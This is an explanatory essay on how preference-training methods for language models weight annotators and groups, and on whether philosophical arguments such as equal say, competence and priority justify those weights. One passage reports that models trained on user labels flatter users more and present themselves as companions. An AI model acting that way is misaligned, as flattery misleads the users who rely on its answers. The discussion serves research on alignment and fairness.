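Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Personalized RewardBench* that a reward model can score well on a benchmark without improving the answers of the policy it trains. They built a benchmark of response pairs in which both responses are of good general quality but only one meets a particular user's needs. Scores on this benchmark tracked the quality of the resulting answers more closely than scores on earlier benchmarks did, both when a reward model picked the best of several answers and when it guided reinforcement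 learning.

Accuracy can also mislead for theoretical reasons. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can teach a policy extremely slowly if it gives the policy's answers nearly identical scores. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) adds that accuracy counts all misranked pairs as equally harmful, although some have no effect on training or even help it. For policies trained directly on pairs, *Preference learning made easy* (2025) shows that a lower DPO loss does not necessarily raise the win rate.

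Accuracy may better predict a policy's performance when the test pairs are specifically about culture. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models to train policies. Accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' performance, while accuracy on a cultural benchmark explained more than 60%. SCPO's gains might therefore carry over to a policy's answers if distinctive pairs capture culture.

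The most direct test is to let members of a group talk to the trained models. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues did this for individuals. The 530 returning participants, from 52 countries, talked with four versions of Llama without knowing which was which. On a 100-point scale, they rated a model trained by DPO on everyone's PRISM labels 4.3 points above the original. A model that also learned each person's preferences scored only 1.5 points above the DPO model.

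Both preference-trained models wrote longer opening replies than the original model, averaging 355 characters instead of 306, and adjusting for length removed much of the pooled model's advantage. Models trained on the labels also flattered users more and presented themselves more as companions. A model that learned these widely rewarded habits could fit many groups' labels better without learning anything specific to any group.

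## Giving groups explicit weights

If a dataset records each annotator's group, a developer can set the groups' weights directly. The simplest way is to divide each comparison's weight by the number of comparisons from that group. In the example of 400 comparisons from graduates and 25 from people who did not finish school, each comparison from the smaller group then counts 16 times as much as one from the larger, and each group starts with half of the total weight. But the model may still learn one group's preferences less well than the other's. In 2024, researchers proposed adjusting the weights during training according to how badly the model fits each group's labels.

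### Minimising the worst group's loss

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, define a group's loss as the average DPO loss over its pairs, and train the policy to minimise the largest group loss. Other researchers had already used this objective for training image classifiers and pretraining language models.

The method, group-robust preference optimization, alternates between two updates. One multiplies each group's weight by exp(step size × group loss) and rescales the weights so that they sum to one. The other trains the policy, giving each pair the weight

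group weight × sigmoid(−z) / group's share of the data

The table follows two groups that start with equal weights and have losses of 0.4 and 0.9. A policy would have these losses if it gave each label a probability of 67% in the first group and 41% in the second. The step size is 0.5. By the third update, the policy has begun to respond to the new weights.

| Update | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 | Weight, group 1 | Weight, group 2 |
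|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 44% | 56% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 38% | 62% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 34% | 66% |

If the losses had stayed at 0.4 and 0.9, group 2 would have had 92% of the weight after ten updates. If the losses become equal, the weights stop changing, but group 2 keeps its larger share. Its share shrinks only if its loss falls below group 1's.

The objective ignores how many people each group contains. In the 70/30 example, suppose the 70 annotators who prefer A form one group and the 30 who prefer B form the other. Any margin above zero raises the second group's loss, and any margin below zero raises the first's. The larger of the two losses is therefore smallest at z = 0, where the policy has not moved from the reference policy. Groups of 99 and 1 would give the same result.

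Ramesh and colleagues avoid this stalemate by adding the group's name to the prompt, so the policy can learn a different answer for each group. The weights then matter only because all groups share the same parameters. This requires knowing each user's group when the model answers.

### Trading the worst group against the average

The worst-group objective accepts any loss to other groups, however large, if it helps the worst-fitted group and leaves no other group worse off than that. Ramesh and colleagues therefore also describe a compromise:

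(1 − c) × average group loss + c × largest group loss

Here c runs from 0 to 1, and the average can count some groups more than others. Suppose a change to the policy would lower group 2's loss from 0.9 to 0.8 but raise group 1's from 0.4 to 0.6. The average rises by 0.05 and the largest loss falls by 0.1, so the change is an improvement under the compromise only if c is above one third. The compromise also guarantees every group some weight. With two groups and c = 0.5, each group's weight is at least 25%. Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of c to future work.

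They tested it on simulated data in which one of two groups supplied 20% of the pairs. Raising c from 0 to 1 lowered the worst group's squared loss and raised the average loss. Their chart shows the worst group's loss at roughly 18 to 20 and the average at roughly 14 to 16.

### Experiments on simulated and survey data

In the main simulations, Ramesh and colleagues trained simple policies on 300 pairs and compared the method with ordinary training and with dividing by group size. When the groups differed only in size, dividing by size did nearly as well as the method, and in one case exactly as well. The method's adaptive weights helped more when one group's pairs were harder to learn.

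Those pairs were hard because Ramesh and colleagues built them from the two most similar responses, while the other group compared the two least similar. The labels always favoured the response with the higher true score, so the worst group's pairs were hard but correctly labelled, which is the best case for the method. Even so, in some simulations the version with the squared loss reduced the worst group's loss on held-out pairs but chose worse responses than ordinary training did.

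To test this on a language model, they trained Gemma-2B on GlobalOpinionQA survey questions from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using the squared loss. The worst-fitted country had a lower loss and higher accuracy than under ordinary training, and the countries' losses were closer together. The charts don't show exact values or an average across countries, but their scale implies that accuracy for the worst-fitted country rose by well under 15 percentage points.

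Two countries received extra weight, and the model had already fitted both poorly before preference training. If the numbering follows the paper's listing order, they were Egypt and Japan, and Japan supplied the most data of the five countries. The worst-fitted group is therefore not necessarily a minority.

The experiment also could not help people who held minority views within their country. The preferred response was always the country's most common answer, and the rejected one was a random alternative, so no label favoured a less common answer, whatever weight the country received.

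### Regret instead of loss

In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (2026, first posted in May 2024), Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis aim instead to minimise the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is the average score it would give responses from a policy trained for it alone, minus the average score it gives responses from the shared policy.

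Loss measures how poorly the policy predicts a group's labels, so it can be high even when no policy could do better. If a group's labels are coin flips, no policy can reduce its loss below 0.69. But the group's regret is zero under any policy, because random labels give every response the same score.

Regret also accounts for how much each group has at stake. Suppose one type of person chooses A over B 88% of the time and another chooses B over A 73% of the time, which correspond to score leads of 2 and 1. If the policy gives A with probability p, the regrets are about 2 × (1 − p) and p, ignoring the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. They are equal when p is two thirds. Minimising the largest loss would instead leave the policy at its reference odds.

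Adding a constant to all of a group's scores doesn't change its regret, so regret meets one of the requirements in Shirali and colleagues' argument for averaging. But regret, like an average of scores, gives a group less weight if its members choose erratically.

Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, also judge each group by its own standard. Their method is based on group relative policy optimization, a form of reinforcement learning in which "group" normally means several answers to one prompt. It subtracts a preference group's past average reward from each new reward, then divides the result by the spread of that group's past rewards. If one group's rewards average 0.8 and another's 0.3, a reward of 0.5 discourages an answer for the first group and encourages one for the second. On a film recommendation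 task with four options, the method raised accuracy from 63.8% to 65.8%.

### Inferring annotator types

Chidambaram and colleagues do not need to know anyone's group. They assume a fixed number of annotator types and train one policy per type by alternating two steps. The first step estimates the probability that each annotator belongs to each type, based on how well that type's policy predicts all of the annotator's labels. The second step trains each type's policy on everyone's labels, weighting each annotator by the probability that they belong to that type.

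Suppose one type's policy gives an annotator's label a probability of 0.8 and another's gives it 0.4. If the types are equally common, the annotator has a 67% chance of belonging to the first type. After three such labels, the chance is 89%, since the probabilities multiply to 0.512 and 0.064.

They then train a single policy on all the labels, giving more weight to annotators who probably belong to types with high regret. On simulated annotators based on survey answers from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, the largest regret fell from 3.18 under ordinary DPO to 1.73. Mexico had the largest regret in both cases, although Mexicans made up 30% of the annotators and Britons only 15%. On simulated personalities, the largest regret fell from 4.14 to 3.44. The method calculates regret from the policies trained for the inferred types, so it can protect a real group only if it identifies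 that group correctly.

### Why pairs can hide types

Chidambaram and colleagues prove that one comparison per person cannot reveal the types, however many people take part. Suppose half the population prefers formal answers and the other half prefers casual ones equally strongly. Every comparison then splits 50/50, as it would if nobody cared about formality.

A choice among three responses can distinguish the two populations. Suppose that for people who like formality, a formal answer scores 2, a neutral one 0 and a casual one −2, and that for the others these scores are reversed.

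| Population | Formal | Neutral | Casual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half like formal answers, half like casual ones | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| Nobody cares | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Few people choose the neutral answer if everyone has a strong preference one way or the other. An econometric theorem from 2012 generalizes this. Having each person choose once among three options is enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, given unlimited people and sufficiently varied responses. The theorem assumes that scores are weighted sums of known features and that people's preferences are unrelated to the responses they see.

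*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves a related limit for anonymous comparisons in general, which reveal how people split but not why.

Three-way choices are necessary only when each person gives very few labels, although the subtitle of Chidambaram and colleagues' paper is "The Necessity of Ternary Preferences". They also show that many varied comparisons from one person can reveal that person's preferences, but the number needed grows with the complexity of the scores.

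The personality simulation included two exactly opposite types and one choice per person. The table shows how often the best policy for each type predicted that type's choices.

| Training | Type 1 | Type 2 (opposite of type 1) | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy, ordinary DPO | 53% | 51% | 67% |
| Inferred types, pairs | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| Inferred types, three-way choices | 58% | 58% | 63% |
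| Known types, more data | 76% | 77% | 71% |

Three-way choices helped with the opposite types, but the results were far below those for known types. The theorem guarantees that unlimited data would contain the information, but this method recovered only part of it.

### An outside comparison

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, tested their own versions of both approaches while evaluating a method for removing annotators' shared biases. Their method gives annotators a bias parameter for a chosen attribute, such as length, and changes DPO's pair weight to sigmoid(−z − b), where b is positive if the annotator's estimated bias favours the response they chose. At z = 0, a label has a weight of 0.27 if it agrees with a bias of 1 and 0.73 if it goes against it.

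The experiment used pairs of UltraFeedback responses, signed with first names that American readers associate with women or men and with Black or white people. Sixty simulated annotators, in three classes of 20, labelled the pairs. All three classes favoured women's names, but one class disagreed with the other two about names associated with Black people. The table shows how often a small Qwen model signed with each kind of name.

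| Training | Women's names | Names associated with Black people |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 50% | 52% |
| DPO | 96% | 99% |
| Worst-group weighting | 93% | 94% |
| Inferred types, smallest maximum regret | 92% | 70% |
| BA-DPO | 55% | 61% |

The second column is a fairer test of the two group methods than the first, because they address disagreement and every class shared the bias in the first column. Worst-group weighting was given the three classes, yet it barely moved the model towards the dissenting class.

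The method for inferring types did not find the classes, even though its 70% looks better. It put 54 to 58 of the 60 annotators into one type. Ferrara and colleagues attribute the lower figure to averaging with a second policy that had the opposite bias, and the result varied widely between runs. Each annotator judged many pairs, so the theorem about single comparisons doesn't explain the failure. The classes differed mainly in their response to one kind of name, which may have been too weak a signal. Chidambaram and colleagues warn that their procedure is sensitive to its starting point, so another implementation might have done better.

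### When high loss is misleading

Some moral views give priority to the worst off, but the group with the highest loss may not be the worst off. Its members may have clicked carelessly or asked harder questions. Suppose one group labels at random and has a loss of 0.69, while another has a loss of 0.40. With a step size of 0.5, the first group would have about 95% of the weight after 20 updates. The largest loss would remain at 0.69 however well the policy fitted the second group, so improving that fit would not lower the objective.

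Using regret meets this objection when labels are random, but not when mistakes are systematic, such as when a whole group misreads the instructions. A developer could apply the same idea to loss by training a separate model on each group and subtracting that model's loss on held-out pairs from the shared policy's loss. Difficult questions would then count against the shared policy only as far as the separate model did better on them.

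### Choosing the groups

The choice of groups can determine whether the method has any effect. Suppose that two countries have equal numbers of young and old annotators, and that in both countries the loss is 0.9 for the young and 0.3 for the old. Grouping by age moves weight to the young, but grouping by country gives two equal losses of 0.6, so the weights never change.

Ramesh and colleagues reply that many datasets come with known groups, and suggest clustering or consulting experts where they do not. Neither suggestion determines which differences should matter. Ferrara and colleagues face a similar choice when they decide which attributes of a response count as bias. They call the choice normative and say the people affected should be involved. Sometimes the available data determines the groups. Wang and colleagues had no user profiles for a collection of book reviews, so they used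 each review's star rating as its group, which meant one reader could belong to several groups.

A developer who infers types doesn't have to choose demographic categories, but must still choose how many types to look for. Chidambaram and colleagues concede that real preferences probably vary continuously, but they defend types as an approximation that is standard in psychology and economics and makes the results easier to interpret.

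People also belong to several groups at once. A developer could make every combination a separate group, but the groups quickly become small. Four age bands, two genders, three levels of education and five regions make 120 combinations, so PRISM's 1,500 participants would average about 12 per group.

Small groups make the weights unstable. Ramesh and colleagues' algorithm draws one pair at a time and scales up its loss, more so for smaller groups. With a step size of 0.01, a pair with a loss of 0.9 multiplies its group's weight by about 2.5 if the group supplies 1% of the data, but by only 1.02 if it supplies half. Their guarantee also weakens as the smallest group shrinks. If that group has 1% of the data, the same guarantee takes ten times as many training steps as it would at 10%.

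Drawing every group equally often removes the guarantee's dependence on the smallest group, but Ramesh and colleagues found their own sampling scheme more numerically stable. Neither scheme adds information about a group with only a few dozen pairs. A large weight on those pairs may make the model memorise them, and a few careless clicks among them could determine which group appears worst off.

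## What could justify unequal weights

Giving one group's labels more weight reduces everyone else's share of the total weight. Political philosophers and voting theorists have long argued about when it is acceptable for some people's votes to count more than others'. Their arguments apply only partly to preference labels, because many annotators work for pay, follow written instructions and may never use the model they help to train.

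### Equal say

The usual starting point is that everyone's opinion should count equally. *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision Making* notes that political theorists widely regard this as the defining feature of democracy. The case for it rests on fairness as well as good decisions, and *Authority, Equality and Democracy* argues that fairness itself requires an equal distribution of political power.

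Weighting every pair equally gives more say to people who label more pairs. If one annotator labels 910 pairs and nine others label 10 each, the first starts with 91% of the weight. Stanford's course materials, *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of an AI assistant that learns from past reviews of conference papers. People who write many reviews tend to be senior researchers at leading institutions and native English speakers, so the assistant learns mainly from them.

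Giving each person equal total weight makes the results less precise. Each comparison from the nine less active annotators, including any mistaken ones, would count 91 times as much as one from the busy annotator. Survey statisticians estimate the effective sample size by dividing the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. By that formula, the 1,000 comparisons would be about as informative as 111 equally weighted ones. Collecting more labels from the nine would be better than giving extra weight to the few they gave. Even then, equal say among annotators gives users an equal say only if the annotators are representative of them.

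People can have an equal say even if their pairs get different weights at some training steps. Voting theorists call an election anonymous if it treats voters equally, meaning that swapping two people's ballots never changes the result. An and colleagues show that their soft Copeland loss has this property because it applies the same formula to every label. By the same reasoning, DPO has it too, since its pair weights depend on what a label favours and not on who gave it. A method that scores annotators for reliability lacks this property, so it needs some other justification.

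Anonymity is a weak test, however, because an election official who threw away every ballot for the losing candidate before announcing the totals would also pass it. Selective DPO does something similar when it drops all thirty minority labels in the 70/30 example.

### Competence

If a question has a correct answer, people who are more likely to know it have a claim to more weight. The mathematics goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If people each have the same chance, above one half, of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, with its chance approaching certainty (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021). With 101 people who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

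When people differ in ability, equal votes are no longer the best rule. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), by Nitzan and Paroush, studies people who share an objective but differ in their ability to identify the right course of action. If someone is right with probability p, their vote multiplies the odds on the option they choose by p/(1 − p). Independent votes multiply together, so their logarithms add up, and the best weight for each person is

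ln(p / (1 − p))

This assumes that both options were equally likely to be right before anyone voted.

| Person | Chance of being right | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.9 | 2.20 |
| Second person | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| Third person | 0.6 | 0.41 |

The expert outvotes the other two together, and it would take six people of their ability to overrule the expert. With these weights, the group is right 90% of the time, compared with 79% under a simple majority vote.

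Weighting votes by competence can still leave less competent people with some influence. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, consider two experts who are right 90% of the time and three other people who are right 60% of the time. The best rule follows the experts when they agree and the majority of the other three when the experts disagree. This rule is right 92.7% of the time, compared with 90% for one expert alone and 87.7% for a simple majority of all five.

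The theory can also justify the near-unanimous policies that DPO produces at a small beta. Suppose the 70/30 question has a right answer and each annotator independently has a 70% chance of finding it. The odds that A is right are then (7/3)^40, or about 500 trillion to one. In that case, a model should give A almost every time, and the thirty labels for B are mistakes.

All of this depends on there being a correct answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the controversial premise of jury theorems and suggests that judgments of taste may have no correct answer. Shapley and Grofman propose avoiding this problem by defining the correct choice as the one that a majority of an infinitely large population would make. Under that definition, an annotator who agrees with the majority 40% of the time has a weight of ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41, so their label for B counts as evidence for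 A, as it can under RGPO. Counting it this way is sound only if the aim is to predict the majority's choice.

The independence of annotators' errors is also doubtful. Annotators who read the same ambiguous instruction may all make the same mistake, and adding more of them would not correct it. Shapley and Grofman give an extreme example in which one of three people is certain to be wrong, though nobody knows which, so if all three agree, they must all be wrong. Methods that give unanimous pairs the most weight assume that annotators' errors are not linked in such ways.

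Finally, someone has to know each person's p. In *Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability*, Berend and Sapir call full knowledge of people's competence a very restrictive assumption that often fails. For mathematics or factual questions, developers can test annotators on items with known answers. They could also ask people how confident they are, since Dietrich's *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures* extends the theory from votes to other inputs, such as degrees of belief. But stated confidence helps only if it matches accuracy, so that people who say they are 90% sure are right about 90% of the time.

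### Intensity

Majority voting ignores how much people care. In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), the political scientist Robert Dahl considered a bare majority that slightly prefers one option and a large minority that strongly prefers another. *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory* (Kendall and Carey, 1968) quotes him as writing of majority rule that "probably no one would advocate the Rule for every situation". In the paper's domestic version of the problem, two couples are deciding how to spend an evening. Three of the four people have only mild preferences, but the fourth is exhausted and badly wants to sit and chat. Many people would let him have his way.

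Part of the political case for heeding minorities with intense preferences does not apply to training data. Kendall and Carey observe that Dahl gives no ethical justification for departing from majority rule but does appeal to stability. Outvoting an annotator does not threaten stability. The remaining argument is that a large benefit to a few people can outweigh a small benefit to many, which requires comparing benefits between people.

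Reports of strength are a poor basis for that comparison, partly because people use rating scales differently. Kendall and Carey doubt that polls asking whether people agree "strongly" or "mildly" measure intensity in a way a political system could use. People who know that stronger words bring more weight also have a reason to exaggerate. If two annotators who disagree about a pair both exaggerate, their labels have equal weight again, and their ratings no longer contain information about strength.

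Annotators can exaggerate even without a rating scale. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study annotators who label pairs according to preferences they don't hold, to steer the final policy. They prove that, in the worst case, a single such annotator can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In their example, the annotator disagrees strongly with everyone else and gains influence by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

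A method is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting, but this protection can greatly reduce the average benefit. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, any strategyproof method may achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible average benefit, or a tenth with ten annotators. The proof relies on a theorem about voting, which implies that such a method must either always follow one fixed person or always choose between the same two options.

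Under stronger assumptions, they offer a nearly strategyproof method. It estimates each annotator's preferences separately and takes the median, allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. A median barely responds to how far out an extreme value lies, so annotators gain little influence by exaggerating. For the same reason, annotators who sincerely feel very strongly have little extra influence.

These worst-case results do not show that annotators behave this way. People who label responses for pay may not care how the model eventually responds. The incentive is stronger when people volunteer in order to influence a model, or when a developer invites campaigners or religious groups to contribute.

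A developer could instead weight judgments by how much is at stake for each person. Angell and Huseby argue in *The All Affected Principle* that a person's voting weight on a decision should depend on how much it affects their interests compared with other people's. For a question about travelling by train with a wheelchair, wheelchair users would get more weight, however mildly they expressed themselves. This avoids relying on self-reported strength of preference, but someone must judge the stakes for each kind of prompt. According to adambrown.info's summary of his book, Dahl held that no constitutional rule could solve the intensity problem.

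### Priority to the worst off

Another reason for unequal weights is that some people are worse off than others. The philosopher Derek Parfit examined this idea in *Equality or Priority?*, a 1991 lecture published as Parfit (1995). He begins with a case from Thomas Nagel, in which a parent of two children, one healthy and one with a painful disability, must choose where to live. Parfit puts rough numbers on how well off each child would be.

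| Choice | Healthy child | Disabled child | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to the city | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Move to the suburb | 25 | 9 | 34 |

Someone who cares only about the total would choose the suburb. Choosing the city gives the disabled child one more unit and the healthy child five fewer, so it requires counting a benefit to the disabled child at least five times as heavily. Minimising the largest group loss favours the disabled child much more strongly, because it would favour the city even if the healthy child were left with only ten of the 25 units.

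Parfit distinguishes giving priority to the worse off from aiming for equality, since a policy can make people more equal by harming those who are better off. The philosopher McCarthy defends the principle behind the priority view but argues that the view itself fails on ethical and conceptual grounds. Angell and Huseby reject a proposal by Brighouse and Fleurbaey to adjust votes according to how well off people are.

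The argument is also hard to apply to preference training in practice. Parfit stipulates that each unit is a roughly equal benefit to whoever receives it, but equal reductions in a model's loss may not benefit people equally. One group may have a loss of 0.9 because the model misjudges its taste in jokes, while another has a loss of 0.6 because the model misjudges what its members need from medical advice. It would be hard to use Parfit's argument to defend giving the first group priority. Regret is a more suitable measure, but only if the scores used to calculate it reflect how much the responses benefit people.

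A group can also be badly off in more than one way. A group that the model serves badly may be prosperous, and a poor group may like the same answers as everyone else. A developer who appeals to priority should say which disadvantage the weights are meant to offset.

### Standards that no vote should override

Some preferences should perhaps not count at all. The Stanford materials, drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, list three situations in which a system might override what people say they want: the preference seriously harms third parties, people formed it under poor conditions such as fatigue or manipulation, or it would cause collective harm if everyone acted on it. Suppose a user asks for a stranger's home address and 90 of 100 annotators prefer the reply that reveals it. The stranger is not one of the annotators, so even a fair count of the labels would leave out the person with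 the most at stake.

Changing the weights is the wrong way to enforce such a standard. With an even reference policy, DPO would favour the refusal only if each of the ten labels for it weighed more than nine times as much as a label for the other reply. If 99 of 100 people preferred to reveal the address, the factor would have to exceed 99. Whether the model protects the stranger's privacy should not depend on how many people would ignore it. A developer can instead remove such pairs, label them according to a written rule, or train the model on the rule separately.

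Some methods suppress far more cases than this argument covers. A preference that differs from other people's, or from a global reward model's, does not necessarily harm anyone. The Stanford materials warn that "community standards" may just be the norms of the dominant group. A rule that overrides annotators therefore needs a reason that people outside that group could accept.

### Matching weights to reasons

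The table shows the justification that each kind of weighting would need. In the second row, "less weight" means less than DPO gives.

| Weighting | Reason it would need | What would have to be true | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| By model error: more weight for misranked pairs (DPO) | Equal say | People supply equal numbers of comparable pairs | Prolific annotators dominate, and a small beta nearly eliminates the minority's answer |
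| By model error: less weight for misranked pairs, or none (FocalPO, Selective DPO) | Competence | The model judges the pair better than the annotator did | An uncommon taste looks like a mistake |
| By an assumed error rate (robust DPO) | Competence | The rate counts only errors | A rate estimated from disagreement includes sincere dissent |
| By stated confidence | Competence | People who are surer are more often right | People can be sure of a taste that has no right answer |
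| By stated strength (scaled loss) | Intensity | People use the words alike and honestly | Emphatic or strategic annotators gain influence |
| By agreement with others (RGPO) | Competence | There is a right answer and errors are independent | Dissent lowers a person's reliability score |
| By group loss (worst-group training) | Priority to the worst off | A high loss means that the model serves the group badly | Careless labels and hard questions also raise the loss |

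Four of the seven weightings depend on competence, so they apply only to questions that have right answers, but these methods usually apply one formula to a whole dataset, which may contain arithmetic, requests for advice and jokes. An argument for discounting a label on a sum does not justify discounting a label on a joke. A formula that uses only a margin or a count of votes cannot distinguish between the two.

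A developer could sort the prompts first, then weight judgments by competence where answers are checkable, weight people equally on matters of taste, and apply fixed rules to serious harms. Some prompts would be hard to classify. For example, the date of Malaysia's independence has two defensible answers, though it looks like a question of fact.

### Whether the choice is unexamined

An and Du argue that machine-learning systems combine people's preferences "often implicitly and without explicit normative scrutiny". If this is true of preference losses, some people's judgments count for more without anyone having considered whether they should.

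Developers' published reasons for particular choices partly support this. Rafailov and colleagues (DPO's weight), Meta (its margin term), and Wang and colleagues (the scaled loss) each chose deliberately and gave a reason, but the reason concerned performance, not whose judgments would gain weight. Three cases cannot show how developers in general decide.

The charge is too sweeping if it includes research on new losses, because some of that research did consider whose preferences would lose, even if one can disagree with the choices made. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues openly set out to suppress niche tastes.

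One defence of unequal weights is that developers choose them for accuracy, which benefits everyone. For mathematics and programming, this is a good argument from competence, because a test can check the answers without asking what most people prefer. For advice or style, developers usually measure accuracy by agreement with held-out labels or with a language model judge, and either may favour the majority. If so, the score already reflects a decision about whose preferences count and cannot justify that decision.

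Data collection and written guidelines may also matter more than the loss. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that annotators' judgments guide what a model learns to value, but project managers or clients often select which values take priority. If the guidelines tell annotators to choose the more detailed answer, annotators who prefer short answers will label against their own taste, and no loss can recover a preference that appears in none of the labels. The choice of annotators can also have a larger effect than the loss. The busy annotator in the earlier example had 91 times as many labels as each of the others, whereas DPO gives a pair at a margin of −2 only seven times the weight of a pair at 2.

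This is a good reason to examine guidelines and recruitment first. The weights still matter, because they determine how training resolves the disagreements that remain in the labels.

Many labels now come from AI judges, as in UltraFeedback, so weighting pairs unequally need not favour any person directly. But a judge's choices depend on its training and instructions, so the question of whose preferences count applies to those instead. Using a single judge also weakens any argument from the wisdom of crowds, because its judgments may all share the same biases.

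Developers may need to justify their weights even if no weighting is neutral. The Stanford materials accept that none is neutral and conclude that developers should make the choice consciously and openly. Some weightings are also easier to defend than others. Parfit describes a view on which equality is the default and giving some people more requires a moral reason. On that view, a developer who departs from equal weight per person needs a reason, such as competence or priority, and evidence that the weights reflect it.

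The Stanford materials suggest recording, for each such decision, the value it serves, the value it sacrifices, who benefits and whom it harms. For Selective DPO, the record might list higher benchmark scores as the gain, sincere minority judgments as the loss, people with common tastes as those who benefit, and people with uncommon tastes as those it may harm.
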